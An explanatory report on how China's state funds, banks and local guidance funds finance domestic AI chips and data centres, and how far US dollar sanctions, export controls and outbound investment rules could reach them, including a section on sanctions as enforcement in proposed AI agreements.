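# Chinese state finance for domestic AI chips and data centres, and the reach of dollar sanctions

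## What are dollar sanctions, and how could they reach a chip factory or a data centre?

China's government pays for much of the country's chip industry and for a growing share of the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The money comes from state investment funds, local governments and state banks, and most of it is in yuan, China's own currency. The United States has for decades used its central place in world finance to punish foreign governments and firms. These measures, often loosely called dollar sanctions, cut a target off from American banks and investors and from the foreign companies that depend on them. It is disputed how much they could affect an industry whose money rarely leaves the Chinese banking system. The answer matters for trade policy and for any future agreement to limit AI.

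The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is in charge of US sanctions. *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (OFAC, 2026) dates its creation to December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction after China entered the Korean War. China is now the world's second-largest economy. Schott (2021) pointed out in *Raising a Caution Flag on US Financial Sanctions against China* that no sanctions campaign since the Second World War had comprehensively targeted a large, diversified economy so closely tied into world supply chains.

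### What the money has to buy

An AI data centre is a building full of AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend, which are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside it to supply data fast enough. Factories called fabs make both kinds of chip on silicon wafers, and other plants then package them together. A fab needs chipmaking equipment, above all the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on the wafer. The data centre also needs a great deal of electricity. Several of these steps depend on very few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Taiwanese firm TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips (the main processors) at around 90 percent. Two or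 three companies dominate HBM, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The paper adds that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

By the same paper's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster of 10,000 would have cost more than $300 million, excluding the building. A Chinese operator can buy land, concrete and electricity at home for yuan, but sellers of foreign machines and chips often want dollars.

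### One dollar payment, step by step

Suppose a chip maker in Shanghai orders a $20 million machine from a Japanese toolmaker, which invoices in dollars. The chip maker asks its bank to pay, and the bank takes the equivalent in yuan from the chip maker's account. The bank keeps its own dollars at Citibank in New York, in a correspondent account (an account that one bank holds at another). The toolmaker's bank in Tokyo has a similar account at JPMorgan Chase.

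The Shanghai bank now sends an instruction, usually over SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. SWIFT does not move money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and "De-Risking" Issues* describes it as neither a bank nor a clearing and settlement system. Citibank deducts $20 million from the Shanghai bank's account and pays JPMorgan. It can pay through the accounts both banks hold at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, or through CHIPS, which South China Morning Post's *How the US uses the dollar payments system to impose sanctions* identifies as the main settlement network for large dollar payments. JPMorgan adds the money to the Tokyo bank's account, and the Tokyo bank credits the toolmaker.

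The machine goes from Japan to China, but the payment goes through New York, where the US government can stop it. Citibank and JPMorgan must obey OFAC, and like most banks they run software that compares the names in each payment with OFAC's lists. If the chip maker is on the main list, the bank must freeze the $20 million in a separate interest-bearing account in the United States and report it within ten business days. The toolmaker isn't paid, and the chip maker doesn't get its money back. If the rules forbid the transaction but nobody involved is under a freeze, the bank refuses the payment. Washington can also forbid American banks to keep an account for the Shanghai bank, which would close this route to all of that bank's customers, including soybean importers. A Chinese bank with a branch in New York could use the branch instead of Citibank, but OFAC's rules bind every entity in the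 United States, including branches of foreign banks.

Foreign firms can also break the rules from abroad, because OFAC prohibits non-Americans from causing Americans to violate sanctions. In 2023 Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco company in Mumbai, agreed to pay $332,500 over a shipment of tobacco to North Korea. The shipment did not pass through the United States, but the customer had paid in dollars, and American banks had unknowingly handled the money.

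Payments can avoid New York, but the alternatives are poor. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, traces a similar payment for Belarusian fertiliser and examines what happens after the United States sanctions the Belarusian bank. The bank can look for a chain of intermediaries outside the United States, but each extra bank adds checks and ties up capital. Without the Federal Reserve to settle the payment, each bank also risks the next one failing to pay. Otherwise the exporter can invoice in yuan or roubles, or move to a local bank that still has good dollar connections.

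### Four financial tools

Blocking sanctions are the most severe kind. They freeze whatever the target owns in the United States or in the hands of US persons, a term that covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, anyone in the United States, and American companies with their foreign branches. The target keeps legal title to the property but cannot use it. Without a licence, US persons may not deal with the target in any currency. OFAC names targets on its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. Under its "50 Percent Rule", the freeze also covers any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if that company appears on no list. This could matter a good deal in an industry with so much state ownership, because blocking one state fund would automatically block every firm in which the fund owned at least half, though not firms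 in which it held a smaller stake.

A much narrower sanction forbids US persons to trade a firm's shares or bonds but leaves its bank accounts and ordinary business alone. In November 2020, President Trump imposed such a ban on Chinese military-linked companies by executive order. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, has been on the resulting list since June 2021, under a programme that does not block its property.

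The Treasury's outbound investment rules ban US persons from some deals with Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require them to notify the government of others after closing. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* explains that US persons also may not knowingly direct a foreign firm's deal that would be illegal for an American, so a US citizen running a fund in Singapore cannot sign such a deal on the fund's behalf. The COINS Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, put this programme into statute. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) lists high-performance computing and supercomputing among the sectors the Act adds, which brings the rules closer to covering data centres. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write the new regulations, and Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies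 and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* notes that the old ones stay in force until it does.

Secondary sanctions are penalties on foreigners for dealing with a target, even when no American is involved. OFAC could put a Korean supplier on the SDN List for selling parts to a blocked chip maker for yuan, and a foreign bank that handled the payment could lose its correspondent accounts in the United States. OFAC says that explicit threats of secondary sanctions have become more common, and that most of its programmes have long allowed it to sanction foreigners who give a blocked party "material support". Foreign banks have reason to take these threats seriously. Schott, writing in 2021, notes that the French bank BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for evading US sanctions on Iran, Cuba and Sudan, although Washington had not by then barred any major bank from the American market.

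### Export controls act on goods

People often call export controls "sanctions" too, but the two are different. An export control bans the sale of particular goods, software or services, or requires a licence for it, whatever currency the buyer uses. The Commerce Department runs American export controls. Some apply to a product, such as an advanced accelerator, wherever in China it is going. Others apply to buyers on the department's Entity List, such as Huawei, to which suppliers may not ship American goods without a licence.

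If a toolmaker cannot get a licence for a lithography machine, the buyer's offer to pay in yuan does not help. Export controls therefore work even against a buyer with unlimited domestic money, unless the buyer can make the item at home, find an uncontrolled seller or smuggle it in. Blocking sanctions have the advantage of covering all dealings between the target and US persons, even the purchase of a spare valve or software subscription that no control list mentions. Adding secondary sanctions can deter foreign sellers of such ordinary items too.

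### A loan in yuan

Suppose a state bank lends 10 billion yuan to the same Shanghai chip maker for a new fab. The bank adds 10 billion yuan to the chip maker's account and records a debt of the same size. The chip maker pays a construction company with an account at another Chinese bank, and the two banks settle through their accounts at the People's Bank of China, the central bank. The construction company then buys steel and pays wages. Everyone involved is Chinese, and the loan and payments are all recorded on books in China.

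If OFAC put the chip maker on the SDN List, this loan could go ahead unchanged, because none of the money is in the United States or in American hands. A securities ban would not apply, since the lender is not American and is not buying anything on a stock exchange. The outbound investment rules restrict American money, and this loan includes none. Secondary sanctions come closest to reaching the loan, because OFAC could list the bank for supporting a blocked company. But the damage would fall on the bank's foreign business, and the chip maker would still have its 10 billion yuan.

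The lender does not need foreign money either. The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, a joint study with the research firm Rhodium Group, found that Chinese banks borrow mainly from Chinese savers. At the end of 2022, banks in the G7 countries had claims of $112 billion on Chinese banks, about 1 percent of all cross-border bank claims. If the G7 banks called in all of that money, Chinese state banks would still have their domestic deposits.

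Schott says that sanctions are much less effective when the target stays in its home territory and the government there protects or subsidises it. He adds that American pressure led Beijing to subsidise the sanctioned firms. That pressure can explain only part of China's chip spending, because the Big Fund, the central state fund for chip companies, dates from 2014, well before most of the measures he had in mind.

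### Where the loan still touches the outside world

A chip maker has to spend part of its loan on things that Chinese firms do not make, or do not make well enough, and its foreign suppliers are one way dollar sanctions can reach a fab. According to the Atlantic Council, 77 percent of China's $6.8 trillion trade in goods and services in 2023 was settled in currencies other than the yuan, mostly dollars and euros. A supplier may agree to take yuan instead, perhaps through CIPS, China's network for clearing international yuan payments, and the money then does not have to pass through New York banks. But the supplier may still need those banks for its other sales, and it may have American shareholders or use American parts in its machines. The US government therefore loses the chance to stop the payment in transit, but it can still threaten the supplier.

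Sanctions could also reach a chip company through its foreign investors. Chinese chip companies sell shares to the public as well as borrowing from the state, and those listed in Hong Kong can attract buyers worldwide. American rules can stop some of them from buying. The harm to the company depends on whether state funds or Chinese households will buy the shares instead, which they usually will if Beijing regards the company as strategic.

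The lending bank's own dollar business is the third exposure, and potentially by far the largest. A big state bank that lends yuan to a chip maker also finances trade for thousands of exporters and holds assets abroad. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese banks had $1.5 trillion in cross-border assets at the end of 2022, most of it in G7 currencies. The United States has imposed sanctions on small Chinese banks that helped Iran and North Korea, so the legal mechanism already exists.

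Evidence from other countries suggests how much a bank could lose under sanctions. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute tracked banks before and after they were sanctioned. Among banks that reported any correspondents, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before US designation to 28 percent after it, and the share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 percent. Banks that kept some access to dollars mostly lost their links to the big American banks at the centre of the network, and needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners.

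These losses do not measure what the United States could do alone, because most of the new bank sanctions in the period fell on Russian banks, and the United States, the European Union and Britain often sanctioned the same ones. The Russian cases are also a poor guide to what would happen to one of China's largest banks, which foreign banks would be far more reluctant to stop dealing with.

The sanctioned banks lost yuan correspondents as well, which complicates the idea that yuan banking is safe from sanctions. The summary does not explain why, but a likely reason is that banks able to offer yuan accounts, many of them Chinese, did not want to endanger their own access to dollars. At the same time, unsanctioned banks in the heavily sanctioned countries moved towards the yuan. For Belarus, the yuan almost never offered the shortest route to a foreign bank in 2021, but by 2025 it did so in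 about 20 percent of cases, more than the dollar. Both results concern cross-border payments, whereas the loan to the Shanghai chip maker needs no correspondent bank until the chip maker buys something from abroad.

### Sanctions as a penalty in AI agreements

Some researchers want governments to agree to limit the most powerful AI systems, and such an agreement needs a way to deal with a country that breaks it. A paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, includes a full draft. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a little below what it took to train leading models in 2025. Members would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to monitoring.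 Inspectors would track new chips, starting with the production of logic chips and HBM.

In the outline, enforcement against a country that works towards superintelligence anyway begins with "standard tools of international pressure such as diplomacy and economic sanctions". Members could then escalate to other means of disrupting the work. The outline also includes sanctions as a way to bring reluctant states into the agreement. It does not specify which sanctions or explain how a violator would pay for its chips. The assumption seems to be that the violator needs something from abroad that the coalition can withhold.

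For most countries that is a fair assumption. If a mid-sized state broke the agreement while the United States and China both upheld it, the coalition could cut off its access to both dollars and yuan, leaving it few other sources of money or chips. If China were the violator, the coalition would have just lost one of its two leaders and would be sanctioning a country able to finance its own fabs in its own currency. Scher and colleagues worry about a similar danger with hardware, in which a country joins, builds up a supply chain for AI chips and then withdraws. Their draft therefore treats sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips and allows the coalition to cap yearly chip production. The draft relies mainly on such physical controls, which would work the same way whoever paid.

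Past results are also a reason not to expect too much from sanctions alone. Schott cites research at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, where he works, that counted sanctions as at least a partial success in about a third of cases. In these cases, the sanctioning country generally wanted a modest policy change, and most of the targets were small. Financial measures did better than trade measures. China is a very large country, and giving up its national AI programme would be a major concession.

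No agreement of this kind binds China today. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the matching announcements from the White House and China's State Council. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump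 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The announced terms do not limit chips or training runs, and they set no penalty, financial or otherwise, for a breach.

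## How does the Big Fund raise its money, and what has it bought?

China's central government provides share capital to chip makers through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. A chip maker has to repay a bank loan on schedule, even in years when a new factory is losing money, but share capital has no repayment schedule. The investor gets its money back only by selling the shares, and loses it if the company fails. The Big Fund's early aim, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, was to raise the country's self-sufficiency in chips to 40 percent in 2020 and 70 percent in 2025. The fund consists of three companies, called phases, each with its own shareholders and money.

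### The three phases

Phase I opened in September 2014, three months after the State Council, China's cabinet, proposed such a fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan, or $19.5 billion at the exchange rate used by Fortune (2024). The main investors included the Finance Ministry, the investment arm of China Development Bank, the state cigarette monopoly China Tobacco and the phone company China Mobile, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*, a series from a Japanese research institute. China Development Bank is a policy bank, which lends for government goals and not mainly for profit.

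*Inside China's Largest Semiconductor Investment Fund*, by the data company Sayari, puts the combined stake of China Mobile and China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence electronics firm, at about 10 percent of phase I. Both companies were already on American lists when Sayari traced the fund's shareholders. They fall under the same ban on American share purchases as SMIC, but the ban does not affect the yuan they had put into the fund.

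Phase II followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan, as American restrictions on China's chip industry tightened. According to an analysis on the financial site Anue, summarised in *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, phase II still put fabs first but gave their suppliers more weight than phase I had.

Phase III registered on 24 May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), according to TechNode's *China’s Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). That is slightly more than the first two phases raised together. Fortune compared it with the American CHIPS Act, which offered $53 billion in incentives to companies making chips in the United States. The US government planned to give much of that money as grants, whereas the Big Fund buys shares that it can later sell. Phase III has a 15-year term in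 which to spend its capital, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*.

### Who owns phase III

Phase III has 19 shareholders, all state-owned, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The table shows what they agreed to pay. The figures for the banks come from Zou's *商業銀行首度亮相!六大行出資1140億元入股大基金三期*, a report for the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe.

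| Shareholder | Capital undertaken (billion yuan) | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Ministry | 60 | 17.44 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 36 | 10.47 |
| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) | 21.5 | 6.25 |
| Agricultural Bank of China | 21.5 | 6.25 |
| China Construction Bank | 21.5 | 6.25 |
| Bank of China | 21.5 | 6.25 |
| Bank of Communications | 20 | 5.81 |
| Postal Savings Bank of China | 8 | 2.33 |
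| Eleven others, including the investment company Shanghai Guosheng | 134 | 38.95 |

The six banks together committed 114 billion yuan, almost twice as much as the Finance Ministry. No commercial bank had held shares in either of the first two phases, Zou noted. The banks give the fund a much larger pool of money to draw on because they hold the savings of Chinese households and companies. The ministry must take its share from the state budget, and China Tobacco pays out of its profits.

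Owning shares is riskier for a bank than lending, because a failed company's lenders are repaid before its shareholders. Regulators therefore make banks hold more capital against shares than against ordinary loans, using a multiplier called a risk weight. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, buying 1 billion yuan of shares ties up 400 million yuan of capital at a risk weight of 400 percent, or 250 million at 250 percent. A broker's analyst told Zou that China's new capital rules had lowered the risk weight for shares that a bank buys for policy reasons with special State Council approval, so banks needed less capital to invest in the Big Fund.

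The annual burden is also light. China Construction Bank expects to pay its 21.5 billion yuan within ten years of the fund's registration, an average of a little over 2 billion a year, according to its notice to the Shanghai exchange, *关于对国家集成电路产业投资基金三期股份有限公司投资的公告* (2024). The bank's board approved the purchase by 15 votes to none in November 2023, six months before the fund existed. The bank delayed the announcement until the shareholders had signed their agreement.

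These stakes give Washington a public link between a chip fund and banks with large dollar businesses. ICBC's *Announcement on External Investment*, which reports its 21.5 billion yuan investment, lists the stock code of the bank's US dollar preference shares in its heading. The link does not trigger sanctions by itself. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule extends a freeze from owners to companies they own at least half of, so a freeze on phase III would not extend to its shareholders. A freeze on all six banks would not automatically reach phase III either, because together they own only a third of it. To reach the banks through the fund, American officials would have to decide to penalise them for supporting it.

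### How the money reaches a chip company

The shareholders of each phase first sign a promoters' agreement and set up a company. They agree to pay in a set sum, called the company's registered capital, and can take years to do so. A phase sometimes raises more than its registered capital. Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese-language news, gives phase I's registered capital as 98.72 billion yuan, 40 billion less than the phase raised.

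The fund's board sets the strategy and approves major projects. A separate management company, Sino IC Capital, looks for investments and makes them. China Development Bank founded the company in August 2014 and took 45 percent of its shares.

As of January 2026, phase III had invested in chip companies only through sub-funds, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Backs IC Substrate Maker AKM Meadville* (2026). The most active sub-fund is Guotou Jixin, which started at the end of 2024 with capital of 71 billion yuan, 99.9 percent of it from phase III. It is a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the money and the others supply it and can lose no more than they have committed. A second sub-fund is Huaxin Dingxin. Phase III is also one of the two partners in the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which launched in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan.

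The sub-fund usually buys newly issued shares, so its money goes to the company rather than to an earlier investor. It tends to invest alongside others. When Guotou Jixin bought into AKM Meadville, which makes the small boards that chips sit on inside their packages, the other new shareholders included a Guangzhou state investment group, a Shenzhen private equity fund and a company belonging to the state arms maker Norinco. Provincial and city funds often put in more than the Big Fund does.

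The Big Fund nearly always takes minority stakes. Sayari found that phase I had 74 direct holdings and no majority stake in any of them. Many of the 74 were investment funds, and counting two further layers of ownership brought the total to 2,793 entities. More than 200 of these were registered or active outside China.

Under the 50 Percent Rule, a freeze on phase III would extend to Guotou Jixin, which phase III owns almost entirely, but usually not to the companies in which Guotou Jixin has a minority stake. Washington would have to sanction those companies individually. The Big Fund has invested by taking minority stakes since its early years, so protection from American sanctions was probably not its original reason for doing so.

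### What the first two phases bought

Most of the early money went into chip factories. According to industry data in TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025), phase I put 60 to 70 percent of its capital into chip manufacturing and only about 1 percent each into equipment and materials. About three quarters of phase II's capital also went into factories.

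The main recipients were the contract chip makers SMIC and Hua Hong. Phase I also bought into the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu, the toolmaker NAURA and the design software company Empyrean. In 2020 Big Fund vehicles put $2.2 billion into one SMIC plant. Both that investment and the plant's registered capital were in dollars, so even a state fund's investment in a Chinese factory is not always made purely in yuan.

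By September 2017, phase I had promised 100.3 billion yuan to 55 projects, according to TrendForce figures reported in I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China*. Some of the early deals involved foreign companies. With the fund's support, JCET took over STATS ChipPAC, a Singaporean competitor, and became one of the world's three largest packaging firms. Tongfu formed a joint venture with the American chip designer AMD to run AMD's packaging and testing plants. Such deals need a willing foreign partner and usually foreign currency, so sanctions could stop them far more easily than they could stop a share issue in Beijing.

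Memory became a larger part of the portfolio under phase II. In 2023 the Big Fund put about 13 billion yuan into YMTC, which makes flash memory in Wuhan, and 14.56 billion into Changxin Xinqiao, a memory company in the same group as CXMT. CXMT makes DRAM, which manufacturers stack to produce the HBM used in AI accelerators, so this money is directly relevant to China's supply of those chips. TrendForce's August 2026 article, citing the Chinese press, puts the resulting stakes at about 8.73 percent of CXMT, held directly by phase II, and 23.35 percent of YMTC, held by phases I and II together.

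### What phase III has bought

In the first phase III deal to become public, Guotou Jixin agreed in September 2025 to invest up to 450 million yuan in Piotech Jianke, a subsidiary of the chip-equipment maker Piotech. Piotech mainly makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers, while the subsidiary develops machines that stack chips and bond them together, a process HBM requires. The subsidiary was raising up to 1.04 billion yuan at a valuation of 2.5 billion before the new money, so Guotou Jixin's investment would buy about 13 percent of the company. Few commercial banks would lend to the subsidiary on its own merits, since TrendForce reported that it lost 37 million yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of only 1.15 million.

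Other investments were in obscure but necessary suppliers. Guotou Jixin took 25 percent of Nantong Crystal, which makes synthetic quartz for photomasks, the plates that carry a circuit pattern inside a lithography machine. Nantong Crystal's registered capital rose from 300 million to 400 million yuan at the same time, according to DQIndia's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*. By January 2026 the sub-fund had also invested in AKM Meadville and Quartecs. In August it bought a stake in Zhengxin Semiconductor, a small Shenyang firm whose registered capital was about 11 million yuan afterwards, according to Eastmoney's *国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股正芯半导体* (2026).

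In a larger deal the same month, Guotou Jixin paid 950 million yuan for about 90 percent of a share issue by Primarius, according to Eastmoney's *9.5亿元！大基金三期投资平台重金入局概伦电子* (2026). Primarius is one of China's listed makers of chip design software, which engineers use to lay out and test a chip before manufacture. It was issuing the shares to help pay for two acquisitions. Competitive bidding set the price at 38.8 percent above the minimum. The only other buyer was a railway development fund from Hubei province.

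Phase III has also bought into AI companies. Through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, it invested in Shanghai Oriental Chip Computing, which develops high-performance computing chips. TrendForce's August article lists three more companies: YunSilicon, which makes chips that connect processors across a network; TsingMicro, which makes AI chips that do some of the calculation inside the memory; and Aijieko Xin, a Beijing company that makes general-purpose AI accelerators. In March 2026, DIGITIMES reported that the Big Fund had backed Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots, in a $362 million investment.

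### Has the fund turned to AI?

In August 2026 TrendForce described phase III as a clear break with the earlier phases, with investment shifting from fabs to three areas: advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips. TrendForce took this description from ijiwei, a Chinese chip industry news site that sorted phase III's deals into these groups, and quoted no statement from the fund or the Finance Ministry.

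The equipment part of the claim is well supported but not new. TrendForce described a similar change after the first deal in September 2025. Analysts were predicting a turn to HBM even earlier, when phase III registered in May 2024, according to Chinascope. The connection to HBM in the deals described so far is Piotech Jianke's bonding machines. CXMT, which would have to make the memory itself, received its Big Fund money from phase II.

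The evidence for packaging is thinner. ijiwei counted only two deals by Huaxin Dingxin, which it described as the sub-fund responsible for packaging and reusable chip designs. One was an 18 percent stake in Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, which packages several small chips together as one. The other was 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of Tiansui Xinyuan, a holding company under the design firm VeriSilicon. Tiansui Xinyuan took full ownership of Zhudian Semiconductor in January 2026, according to VeriSilicon's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), but Zhudian's main assets are designs for processing images and driving displays, which have little to do with packaging AI accelerators.

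Two months later, in October 2026, the same sub-fund, Huaxin Dingxin, took 15 percent of a new Hua Hong factory company in Wuxi with registered capital of $4.17 billion, according to Eastmoney's *国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股华虹宏力旗下公司* (2026). Its share is about $625 million, more than four times the size of the Primarius deal. So phase III has added equipment and AI to the fund's older business of building factories.

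### How much of the 344 billion yuan has gone out?

Phase III of the Big Fund has probably invested only a small part of its capital, although there seems to be no public running total. Its deals with a known amount, including the Hua Hong stake, add up to about 6 billion yuan, less than 2 percent of its registered capital. The true figure is higher, because several companies disclosed a new shareholder but not what it paid.

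Phase III has assigned much more than that to its sub-funds. Guotou Jixin's 71 billion yuan alone is about a fifth of the total, and phase III has assigned more to the AI fund and Huaxin Dingxin. But a sub-fund's capital is also money its partners have promised, and they can pay it in over time as the sub-fund finds companies to buy.

Estimates that ignore these steps are far too high. RIETI states that the Big Fund has invested about 700 billion yuan in total. That is close to the 687 billion yuan that the three phases raised or registered, and most of phase III's share had almost certainly not reached any company by late 2026. If all of phase III's shareholders pay over ten years, as China Construction Bank expects to, the fund will receive about 34 billion yuan a year. This is a lot for equipment and software firms, but for large fabs it is one source among several, and state banks lend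 more.

The slow payment schedule is an advantage under sanctions. Most of the 344 billion yuan is still in the state budget and the banks, so the fund holds no large sum that Washington could freeze. Beijing could also ask the shareholders to pay sooner if foreign investors left.

### How the fund gets its money out

The fund's earlier phases have begun to sell shares in listed chip companies. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (February 2026) reported that the fund planned to sell up to 2 percent of Anlogic, a loss-making chip designer in which it held 5.73 percent, and up to 3 percent of a Shanghai silicon company in which it held 15.49 percent. It had already cut its stake in Telink from 6.93 to 5.97 percent and in Suzhou Centec from 14.6 to 14 percent.

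The fund kept most of its shares in each of these companies, and investment funds normally sell mature holdings after 11 years. Phase III was also buying while these sales took place. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), which summarises Caixin's reporting, goes further than the numbers support in concluding that a decade of subsidies is ending and that chip companies must now stand alone.

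A stock market listing makes such sales possible by giving the shares the fund holds a public price and a supply of buyers. CXMT offered 6.69 billion shares, about 10 percent of the enlarged company, in Shanghai in July 2026 at 8.66 yuan each, according to its *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书提示性公告* (2026). The offering was worth about 58 billion yuan, considerably more than phase III would receive from its shareholders in an average year. All the shares were new, so the money went to CXMT and the Big Fund sold nothing. The fund can sell its own shares later to Chinese investors for yuan.

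The largest exit of 2026 was paid for in shares rather than cash. SMIC owned 51 percent of SMNC, a Beijing subsidiary that has made chips on 12-inch wafers since the 2010s. Five state investors owned the other 49 percent. SMIC's *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026) names them as phase I of the Big Fund and four Beijing investment bodies, among them Zhongguancun Development Group and E-Town International. SMNC was not listed, so the five could not sell their shares on an exchange.

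SMIC proposed a share swap in August 2025 and completed it in June 2026. It issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), to the five investors in return for their 49 percent of SMNC (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout*). The deal priced each SMIC share at about 74 yuan and valued all of SMNC at about 83 billion yuan. SMIC now owns all of SMNC, and the Big Fund has become SMIC's third-largest shareholder. The swap was the largest merger or acquisition yet on the Star Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies.

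The Big Fund has exchanged its stake in SMNC for shares in SMNC's listed parent, SMIC. Its money is still in the same factory, but it can now sell the shares in stages whenever Beijing wants the cash. SMIC did not have to borrow or find 40.6 billion yuan to buy out its partners, and no bank had to move that sum. SMIC also did not need foreign investors, which was useful because Americans may not buy its shares.

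The swap itself added no machines, though Lu Kelin, a consultant whom Cao quotes, thought the purchase was meant to ease SMIC's shortage of capacity. SMIC already controlled the plant, but it will now keep all of the plant's profits, which could help it pay for expansion later. The Big Fund put no new money into SMIC in June 2026. It had paid for its stake in SMNC years before.

### The corruption cases

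Bribes can influence how a fund values the unlisted companies it buys into. In July 2022 the Communist Party's discipline commission began investigating the Big Fund, Sino IC Capital and several of their current and former executives, including Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former president. According to China Policy, both men were still awaiting trial in early 2026.

The investigations stopped the fund's investing for some months. It resumed in early 2023, and that March Zhang Xin, who is also the legal representative of phase III, became the fund's head. The fund's large investments in YMTC and Changxin Xinqiao both came that year, so the scandal did not lead Beijing to give up on the method. Investors quoted by Caixin still expected phase III to be more cautious, and to concentrate on materials, equipment and technologies that China cannot easily get elsewhere.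 Its use of separate sub-funds may be part of the same caution, since it leaves less of the money under one management team.

The fund's supporters can point out that its holdings grew despite the scandal. Phase II's 8.73 percent stake in CXMT was worth between 45 and 51 billion yuan at the offer price, depending on whether that percentage dates from before or after the share issue. That is almost a quarter of what phase II raised. Phase I exchanged its stake in an unlisted Beijing factory for a large block of SMIC shares.

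These gains are weak evidence that the fund chose well, because American export controls pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese chips in the same years, which would have lifted the value of almost any large domestic chip maker. The fund also backed expensive failures, including Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that had to go through a bankruptcy reorganisation. A private investor might have pulled out of the sector after a loss like that, but the Big Fund's owners, the Finance Ministry and other arms of the state, followed it with a third phase larger than the first two combined.

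## What do local governments and their guidance funds add?

Provinces and cities that invest alongside the Big Fund usually do so through guidance funds, which put public money into companies or other funds to attract more capital to favoured industries. Yue (2025) reports in *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* that government investment funds supplied more than 80 percent of the money in China's market for stakes in unlisted companies by early 2025. Cities also offer cheap power and subsidised computing, but a guidance fund can buy into a chip maker years before the company earns a profit.

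### How a guidance fund works

A city that wants a guidance fund announces a target size and pays part of it from its budget, commonly 20 to 30 percent. Other investors must provide the rest. In its rules for these funds, the State Council (2025) calls their money "social capital", a term that covers money from state-owned enterprises and state banks as well as private investors. A fund can therefore meet its target for outside capital without any private money.

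Most guidance funds are funds of funds, which put money into smaller sub-funds and leave the choice of companies to the sub-funds' managers. Each manager raises more money and then buys stakes in companies. Some guidance funds also invest directly. Shanghai's Future-oriented Industrial Fund, which registered in January 2025 with 10 billion yuan, all from the government, buys directly into large strategic projects and also acts as the anchor investor in sub-funds, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025).

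The city wants jobs and tax revenue in return. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025) explains that guidance funds typically require their sub-funds to invest in a particular area. For example, a city that puts 100 million yuan into a sub-fund might require the manager to invest 150 million in local companies. If the city has no suitable companies, the manager must persuade one from elsewhere to open a subsidiary there. When dozens of cities make the same demand, the result can be dozens of small chip companies.

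Guidance funds may lose money, and some cities attract other investors by agreeing to bear part of any losses. But the managers are often government employees, and losing state assets can damage their careers. Chambers describes the funds as usually risk-averse for this reason, which conflicts with their purpose of financing risky technology.

### How 1 billion yuan becomes 20 billion

Suppose a city puts 1 billion yuan into a fund of funds, and state companies and banks promise another 3 billion. The city announces a 4 billion yuan fund. The fund commits all 4 billion to sub-funds, on condition that each raises three yuan elsewhere for every yuan it receives, so the sub-funds announce a combined target of 16 billion. The announcements add up to 20 billion yuan, 20 times what the city put in.

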